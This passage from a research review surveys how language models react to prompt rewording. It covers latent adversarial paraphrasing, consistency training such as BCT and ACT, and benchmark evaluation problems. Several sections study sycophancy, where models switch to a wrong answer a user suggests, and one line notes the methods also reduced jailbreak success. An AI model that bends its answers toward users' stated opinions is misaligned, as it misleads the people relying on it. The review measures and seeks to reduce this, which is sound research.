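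The results for the fine-tuned methods also don't show how they handle an unfamiliar kind of prompt change. Their training pairs came from 11 programs, including both DeepWordBug and TextFooler, so only the datasets were new in the tests. The team left tests on full paraphrases to later work.

Repair may also work less well when the question itself is altered. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) altered questions and found that correcting the errors and then answering directly usually gave lower accuracy than leaving the errors in. Its full method, which adds a second component, did better, but under one kind of alteration it performed only about as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

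### Training against shifts inside the model

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tried to avoid choosing a particular kind of prompt change. They first measured how far ten paraphrases of a query were from the original in Llama-2-13B-chat's internal representations. The paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to be further away, and distance correlated with the loss of quality at 0.36. This agrees with Liu and Chu's account of sensitivity, though the correlation is modest.

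Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, shifts the internal vectors directly instead of rewriting the text. It has two loops:

1. The inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the largest shift $\delta$ at one layer that hardly changes the loss on a good answer.
2. The outer loop keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the weights so that the model still produces the good answer.

If $J_0$ is the loss without the shift and $J_\delta$ the loss with it, the two loops solve

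$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \ \text{ subject to } \ |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \min_\theta J_\delta .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is a proxy for "same meaning", because a real paraphrase should not make a good answer much less probable. There may be no actual wording that would produce the shift.

The method trains on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers, without adding paraphrases. The test, RobustAlpaca, has 100 queries with ten paraphrases each and calls for free-form answers. GPT-4o-mini judged how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4's answer to the original query. The table gives the win rate in per cent, first for the worst wording of each query and then averaged over wordings.

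| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B (40 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 / 15.4 | 0.0 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 13.2 |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 1.8 / 13.8 | 1.6 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 13.3 |
| Trained to answer a paraphrase like the original | 3.1 / 11.6 | 1.0 / 10.5 | 1.4 / 13.0 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 2.0 / 15.5 | 1.6 / 14.1 | 4.0 / 14.1 |

The method raised the win rate on the worst wording of each query by 0.6 to 4.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning and had the highest average on all three models in the table. But the gap between wordings stayed large. On Llama-3-8B, the best wording of each query won 49.8% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 45.8 to 47.8 points.

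The gains may also be smaller than the noise. A second set of results for the same method on Llama-3-8B has a worst-wording rate of 5.0% and an average of 17.9%, so the gap between the two sets is larger than the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

Training on artificial shifts seems to help a little with real paraphrases. It might also help with typos, since it doesn't target a particular kind of edit, but Fu and Barez did not test typos or format changes.

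### Training a model to ignore a user's opinion

Some prompt changes leave the question intact but add text that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, if a user writes "I think the answer is B", a model often switches to B. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. A hint that points to an option without giving evidence for it is called a cue.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a remedy known as BCT:

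1. Put a question to the model without a cue, and keep its response, usually with the reasoning that led to it.
2. Add a cue in favour of a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.

With $x$ as the clean prompt, $x'$ as the prompt with the cue, and $\theta_0$ as the original weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

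The method needs no correct answers, because the model supplies its own targets. It deliberately lets the cue sometimes name the right option by chance, since a model that saw only wrong cues might learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs from three question collections, half with reasoning and half without, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. The training cue was always a suggested answer, but it came in 64 wordings and at various places in the prompt. The team also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without cues.

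The tests used other collections of questions, with cues that named a wrong option. They measured how much more often the model chose that option with the cue than without it. On new tasks with the familiar cue, this rate fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86%. The control model's rate was 16%.

Eight other cues were not part of the training. For two of them ("Are you sure?" and the order of the options), the rate instead measures how often the model changed its answer.

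| New cue | Before | Control | BCT | Reduction with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solved example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 71% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 66% |
| A black square that marks right answers in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52% | 34% | 21% | 59% |
| An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 58% |
| A wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% | 26% |
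| The outcome of a bet, when the question is whether the bet was wise | 34% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 11% |
| The order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% | 5% |
| Average | 43% | 38% | 27% | 37% |

BCT therefore carried over almost completely to new tasks but only partly to new cues. The control accounts for 12 of the 37 percentage points in the average reduction. Varying the wording of the training cue mattered a great deal, since training with a single wording reduced the average on new cues by only 20%.

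Chua and colleagues also tested directly whether resistance to opinions protects against rewording. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions, using slang, typos, irrelevant background and other changes of style. The team measured how scattered the model's answers were with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a ,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of versions that led to answer $a$. Ten identical answers give 0 bits. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give 1.16 bits.

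GPT-3.5's average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT. The control also scored 1.10, so the slight rise probably came from the extra fine-tuning and not from the cues. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower value was possible. Learning to ignore a user's opinion therefore didn't protect against rewording. Because the ten versions mixed several kinds of change, the training could still have helped with one of them, such as irrelevant background.

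### The same training on newer models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with a method that works on internal vectors. They call this activation consistency training, or ACT. If $h_{t,l}$ is the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, ACT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{t,l}^{\theta}(x') - h_{t,l}^{\theta_0}(x) \big\|^2 ,$$

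averaged over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. An experiment without training suggested that this could work. When the team copied the vectors from the clean prompt into the run with the cue, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying them at just one layer gave 65%.

The team trained on the same three question sets as Chua and colleagues and tested on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

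| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Both methods, BCT and ACT, helped the Gemma models on a task they had not been trained on, and accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions changed by at most 2.5 points. On Gemini, the gain from ACT was within the margin of error. These figures also count cases where the model would have picked the wrong option without any cue, so they aren't comparable with the 86% reduction on GPT-3.5. Both methods also made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and BCT had the larger effect.

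BCT reduced sycophancy on Gemma 3 4B even though the vectors for the clean and cued prompts moved further apart during training. This is another case in which the model's behaviour improved without the internal similarity that a method like CoIN aims for.

Training and testing used the same kind of cue, so these results don't measure transfer to new cues. A follow-up, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), tests sycophancy even more narrowly, with MMLU questions and stated opinions in both training and testing.

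### New cues and new positions

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT and two newer methods, AttCT and RMCT, on the same data. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns with and without the cue. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. The team trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with a suggested answer before the question, then tested them on new questions with that cue and five others.

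All four methods reduced the effect of the familiar cue, but they reduced the effect of the other five cues less. BCT barely changed how often the Llama model followed the new cues. RMCT transferred best on both models, but its result on Gemma was partly due to a bias towards answering D. The trained Gemma model chose D 54% of the time when questions had no cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist cues for A, B or C.

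The weak result for BCT on Llama contrasts with the 37% reduction on GPT-3.5. Differences in training could explain this. Gupta and colleagues used 1,213 questions instead of 10,000 pairs, kept the cue in one place and asked for a letter without reasoning.

Moving the cue weakened the fixes more than rewording it did. When the cue came before the answer options, unfamiliar wordings lost about as much influence as familiar ones. Among cues that were equally strong before training, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the harmful effect when the cue came before the options, but only 17% when it came after them. BCT made Llama follow wrong cues at the very end of the prompt more often than it had before training. Position affected RMCT on Llama much less.

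The models also did not learn when to trust a cue. On questions that a model got wrong on its own, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as it reduced the influence of wrong ones. Chua and colleagues had seen a related side effect in GPT-3.5. On tasks that mostly required the model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly, BCT lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control.

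Training on one cue may affect others because models process them through the same mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) proposes that a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, carry many kinds of cue to the answer, and that this mechanism is already present after pretraining. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of these heads with the values from the prompt without a cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The heads were therefore still carrying cues after training, so a cue that training had not weakened could still reach the answer.

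### Why a removable cue may be easier to train against

Training a model to resist users' opinions can teach it simply to ignore such remarks, since the question is complete without them. Training it to handle rewording has to teach it that many different expressions mean the same thing, because the new words carry the question's content and can't be ignored. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two kinds of training under equal conditions.

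Chua and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for why BCT fails on option order, where the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. They also note that BCT needs a prompt without the bias, but options always appear in some order.

The quality of the training target may also matter. When a prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, the model's response to the prompt without the cue is usually the better one to imitate. With two paraphrases, there is no clean version to prefer, so the response chosen as the target may be the worse one.

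The closest thing to a test comes from Fu and Barez, who report results for models trained to answer a paraphrase as they would the original query. This is essentially BCT with a paraphrase in place of the cue. This training lowered the average win rate on all three models by 0.3 to 3.8 points, although it raised the win rate under the worst wording. The models, the kind of answer and the measure all differ from those in the sycophancy experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive.

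Being able to remove the added text from a prompt is also not enough for BCT to work well. BCT reduced the effect of an argument for a wrong option by only 11%, even though an argument can be deleted as easily as an opinion. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument into its own reasoning, which learning to ignore suggested answers would not prevent.

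## What is lost when a fix works only in some settings?

A test score is supposed to describe a model, whatever prompt the tester used. If a fix for prompt sensitivity worked in every setting, testers could apply it and stop worrying about wording. None of the fixes covered so far does, so scores still depend partly on the prompt.

Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that tests can therefore understate what a model can do. Performance on a task may vary drastically with the prompt, and nobody can guarantee that a particular prompt is the best one. If $a(p)$ is the model's accuracy under prompt $p$, testing $k$ prompts shows only that

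$$\max_p a(p) \;\ge\; \max_{l \le k} a(p_l).$$

A high score is thus good evidence that the model can do the task, but a low score may only mean that the prompts were poor. This is a problem when the task is dangerous and the tester takes failure as a sign of safety.

Anwar and colleagues cite work that raised GPT-4's accuracy on the MATH problems from 53.9% to 84.3%. Part of that gain may not come from the prompt's wording, because the model also received a program for running code.

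Anwar and colleagues conclude that it might not be possible to remove prompt sensitivity completely, in which case tests should account for it. Instruction tuning helps only to some extent, and writing good prompts by hand works but is too laborious to do for every task. Automatic methods learn prompts from data, so scores may depend on which data they used. This argument isn't a proof, but later results fit it. When Sadrieh trained the same model twice with nearly the same recipe, the average scores differed by more than 6 points.

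### Rankings that change with the wording

Wording can also change which model looks best. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) provided early large-scale evidence of this in *State of What Art?*, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an average of about 200 versions of the instruction, and a team member removed the faulty ones. For the other 14, the team used 7 to 12 versions written by people. Most of the models were open, with up to 15 billion parameters, and each answered 100 questions per version.

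The team measured how well the versions agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's $W$. For $n$ models, let $r_i$ be the average rank of model $i$ over all the versions. $W$ measures how far these averages lie from the middle rank, $(n+1)/2$:

$$W = \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)} \sum_{i} \left(r_i - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose three models are ranked under each of two versions of an instruction. If both rankings are 1, 2, 3, the models' average ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and $W$ is 1. If one ranking is reversed, every model's average rank is 2, and $W$ is 0.

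On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench Hard collection, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one version and ninth under another.

Examples like T0pp exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the team picked the pairs of versions that disagreed most from the 19,900 pairs that 200 versions make. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone will reorder models of similar ability. The BIG-bench tasks used exact matching, which may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. The models date from 2023 or earlier, although *Brittlebench* found that a single change often reordered newer ones too.

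A smaller experiment with four OpenAI models supports the point about understated ability. The benchmark's own instruction scored higher than the estimated average over all versions of the instruction in 72.5% of cases, but lower than the best version found. A tester who used only the benchmark's instruction would usually have overestimated how well the model performs with an ordinary wording and underestimated how well it performs with a good one.

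### How a partial fix can reverse a comparison

A fix can change how models rank if it helps only some of them, even when it is applied to all of them. In the invented example below, the fix helps only model X, and only on task 1.

| | Task 1, templates A / B | Task 2, templates A / B | Average over both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% / 60% | 70% / 50% | 65% |
| Model Y | 74% / 70% | 64% / 60% | 67% |
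| Model X with the fix | 80% / 78% | 70% / 50% | 69.5% |
| Model Y with the fix | 74% / 70% | 64% / 60% | 67% |

Without the fix, model Y has the higher average on both tasks. With it, model X moves ahead overall because of an 18-point gain in one cell of the table. X is now the better choice for someone who plans to use the fix on task 1, but Y is still better for anyone who needs task 2 or can't apply the fix. People in those last two groups would wrongly choose X if they relied on the overall average.

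The same could happen with real models. In Sadrieh's thesis, PPCL worked well on the larger Llama model but poorly on both Qwen models, so comparing Llama with Qwen after PPCL would partly measure how well PPCL suits each of them.

### Repeated work and false assurance

Limited fixes also make more work for people who use a model rather than test it, because they have to repeat the prompt search for every task. To find the best of about 175 instructions for the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all of them on 10 questions, the best 100 on 10 more, and the best 10 on the rest. With 100 questions in total, that takes 3,550 runs, compared with 17,500 for testing every instruction on every question. A company with ten tasks and two models would need 71,000 runs, and more whenever it replaced a model.

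A template ensemble avoids the search but adds runs to every question, even on tasks where it doesn't help.

False assurance may be a greater loss than the computing. Someone might test a fix, get good results and then rely on it under conditions the test didn't cover. This could happen with Batch Calibration when most of the right answers are the same. Even without a fix, testing a model on one kind of prompt change can give a misleading picture of how it handles another. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested two kinds of change on MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Lexical changes replace medical terms with synonyms, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". Syntactic changes reorder or rephrase sentences.

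Alkaeed tested five older models, three of them specialised in medicine or biology, on 100 questions per condition. The table shows the share of valid responses.

| Model | Original | Synonyms | Changed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

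Replacing terms lowered each model's score by 2 to 3 points, and changing sentences lowered it by 5 to 6. A hospital that had tested only synonyms would have underestimated the drop from changed sentences by about half. The specialised models did no better than the general ones, but with 100 questions per condition, the differences between models are too small to interpret.

These numbers are weaker evidence about medical safety than the paper's summary suggests. The summary warns of wrong dosages and other dangerous outputs, but the results table doesn't count such answers or report accuracy. The paper's conclusion mentions a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, which is close to the fall in valid responses. It is also unclear what counts as valid, since one worked example treats a wrong diagnosis as a failure to respond. Some changes to the prompts probably altered the question, because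 one listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

### Steady answers that are wrong

A fix can also make answers more stable without making them more accurate. After Prompt-TIES, for instance, Sadrieh's small Llama model got the question about the engaged couple wrong under every template. A user who asks the same question in two ways then no longer sees contradictory answers that would warn of an error.

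If a model is right half the time on a set of hard yes-or-no questions, and its answers to two wordings of each question are independent, a fix could make the two answers match without changing the model's accuracy.

| | Right both times | Contradicts itself | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After the fix | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Before the fix, asking twice exposed a problem in half the cases, because the two answers contradicted each other, and gave the same wrong answer twice in a quarter of them. After the fix, the answers never contradict each other, and the user gets the same wrong answer twice in half the cases. This is a loss only for users who ask twice. Real answers are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would go in the same direction for any fix that leaves accuracy unchanged.

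Consistency across wordings is useful even when a model's errors have another source. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. It may give the same outdated answer to several wordings of a question about 2023. They take this consistency as a sign that the model has understood the question, even though its answer is wrong. New data might then correct the answer under every wording at once.

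### Users who phrase things differently

Kunievsky and Evans are interested in whether a model responds to what a user wants or to how the user happens to put it. They call the first the user's intent. Their questions ask for numerical estimates, and they split the variance of the model's answers $v$ into three parts. With $I$ as the intent and $p$ as the prompt that expresses it,

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}} .$$

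The residual part is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt several times. *Brittlebench* splits variance in a similar way but measures whether answers are correct, whereas this formula can be used without knowing the correct answers.

The team used questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 intents and 10 paraphrases. The team created the intents by changing a detail such as the user's income, and the paraphrases by translating a prompt through several languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered every prompt 25 times, giving about 1.77 million valid responses in all.

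Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. But the larger models' answers also changed more with phrasing. The smallest models' answers changed little with either, and most of their variation was residual. Questions on social planning were more sensitive to phrasing than those in most other areas, so a figure from one subject may not hold for another.

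A fix that only tries to minimise the phrasing part could therefore produce a model that hardly responds to the question. To guard against this, Kunievsky and Evans combine two quantities. One is the intent share, $IS$. The other is intent as a proportion of intent and phrasing together, $MVS = IS/(IS + AS)$, where $AS$ is the phrasing share. Their index is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$ICI = \frac{2 \cdot MVS \cdot IS}{MVS + IS} .$$

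Suppose a small model has an intent share of 0.20 and a phrasing share of 0.04, and a larger one has 0.50 and 0.20. (The phrasing shares are invented.) The small model has a higher $MVS$ than the larger one (0.83 vs. 0.71) but a lower index (0.32 vs. 0.59).

Kunievsky and Evans also argue that a model that reacts strongly to phrasing may serve some groups worse than others, because a person's phrasing often reflects dialect or education. Their experiment doesn't test this, since the paraphrases came from machine translation and not from different groups of people.

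If models already answer less accurately when users write in non-standard ways, a fix with limited reach could widen the gap. Suppose 80% of users write in a standard way and get right answers 80% of the time, while the other 20% get right answers 70% of the time. Training on standard paraphrases then raises accuracy to 88% for the first group and 71% for the second. Average accuracy rises from 78% to 84.6%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 17. Both groups are better off, but reporting only the average would hide how little the second group gained.

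### When a narrow fix is enough

Many applications don't need a general fix. A company that sorts news articles by sentiment can write one template, insert every article into it and keep the same model for months. Its users never see the template, so the model's performance with other templates doesn't matter.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the purpose, and for a specific application they recommend comparing models by their accuracy under the best template. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first by this measure, at 0.74, though their averages over all templates were only 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who controls the template could reasonably use either model, as long as the best template also does well on fresh examples, which Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking.

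This reply is convincing for the part of the prompt that the developer controls, but a good template won't necessarily protect against typos or unusual phrasing in the text inserted into it. A new model may also respond differently to the same template, and a change in how often each answer is correct can make a calibrated template less accurate, so the developer needs to repeat the test after either change.

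Users write most of the prompt for a chatbot that handles many kinds of request, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest multiplying such a model's best score across prompts by 1 minus the difference between that score and its average. On the rhyming task, this lowers Falcon's score from 0.74 to about 0.32, since $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57) \approx 0.32$.

### Measuring the sensitivity that remains

If no fix removes the sensitivity, a tester can instead measure it by running many prompts and reporting how the scores are distributed. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 250 million altered prompts and model outputs for this purpose. The prompts vary in several features at once, including the wording of the instruction, the separators and the labels on answer options, which can reveal combined effects that testing one feature at a time would miss.

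*DOVE* finds that solved examples in the prompt reduce sensitivity, which agrees with Pecher and colleagues but not with *Brittlebench*. The collection also contains questions that are hard however the prompt is altered, which is another reason to report accuracy alongside sensitivity.

Testing 100 templates in the ordinary way costs 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this cost with a statistical model that educational researchers use for exams. Their method, PromptEval, estimates how a model would do under every template from a small sample of runs:

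1. Choose a small share of all the pairs of template and question, so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on these pairs and mark the answers.
3. Estimate a strength $\theta_i$ for each template and a difficulty $\beta_j$ for each question, using
$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}} .$$
4. Predict the results for the pairs that the model didn't run, and combine them with the real ones to estimate each template's accuracy.

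Testing 100 templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 runs. Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates on MMLU using as many runs as a full test of two templates. In this example, that would be 2,000 runs, or 20 questions per template.

The output is a range of scores, which readers can use in different ways. The median describes typical performance. Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 95% quantile, which only 5% of templates exceed, as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the score an unskilled one might get. The number of templates tested also affects the quantiles less than it affects the spread.

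The formula in step 3 is limited because it always predicts that the stronger of two templates will do better, however difficult the question. If two templates have strengths of 1 and 0, for example, their predicted chances of a right answer are 73% and 50% on a question of difficulty 0, and 50% and 27% on a question of difficulty 1. But real templates often change order from one question to the next, as the interaction shares in Sadrieh's experiments show. PromptEval can still estimate a template's overall accuracy, because errors on single questions partly cancel out, but it is less suited to identifying which answers change with the prompt.

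The estimates also apply only to the templates the tester supplies, so a distribution over 100 neat paraphrases gives little idea of how the model handles typos.

### A paraphrase check in a 2026 benchmark

A smaller check is to reword a test once and see whether the main result changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* for ProtectionBench, which tests what a model would protect first. In one of its 285 prompts, a healthy dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are out in steady rain, and the model has to choose which to bring under cover first. Many models choose the person or animal in such cases, even though the object faces the greater damage.

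Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep all the facts and the order of the two options. Two other models then checked the rewrites, and the team dropped any that either rejected, which left 262. Four of the nine models in the study answered each rewritten prompt four times. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

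| Model | Responses that put the person or animal first | Prompts with at least one such response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) | −5.7 (−11.9 to +0.8) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) | 0.0 (−8.6 to +8.6) |
| Kimi K3 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) | −5.3 (−12.9 to +2.5) |
| Jev 1.13 | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) | −3.1 (−19.9 to +12.9) |

All eight intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues found no statistically reliable change. They add that this supports robustness to these particular rewrites, not to rewording in general.

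Even for these rewrites, the result does not rule out sizeable changes. The data for Jev are compatible with a fall of 22 points. To show that an effect is negligible, a tester has to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. None of the eight intervals would fit inside a margin of 5 points, and four would fit inside 10.

The totals can also hide changes on individual prompts. GLM put the person or animal first at least once on 105 of the 262 prompts (40.08%) under each wording, but these may not have been the same 105 prompts. Counting the prompts on which the result changed would settle this, provided the team also reran the original prompts to see how much the answers vary by chance.

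Finally, the scoring changed along with the wording. For the three models that write free text, a panel of other models had labelled the original answers, but GPT-5.6 Terra alone labelled the answers to the rewrites. If GPT-5.6 Terra labels ambiguous answers differently from the panel, that could hide a real change or create a false one. Labelling both sets the same way would remove this doubt with little extra work.
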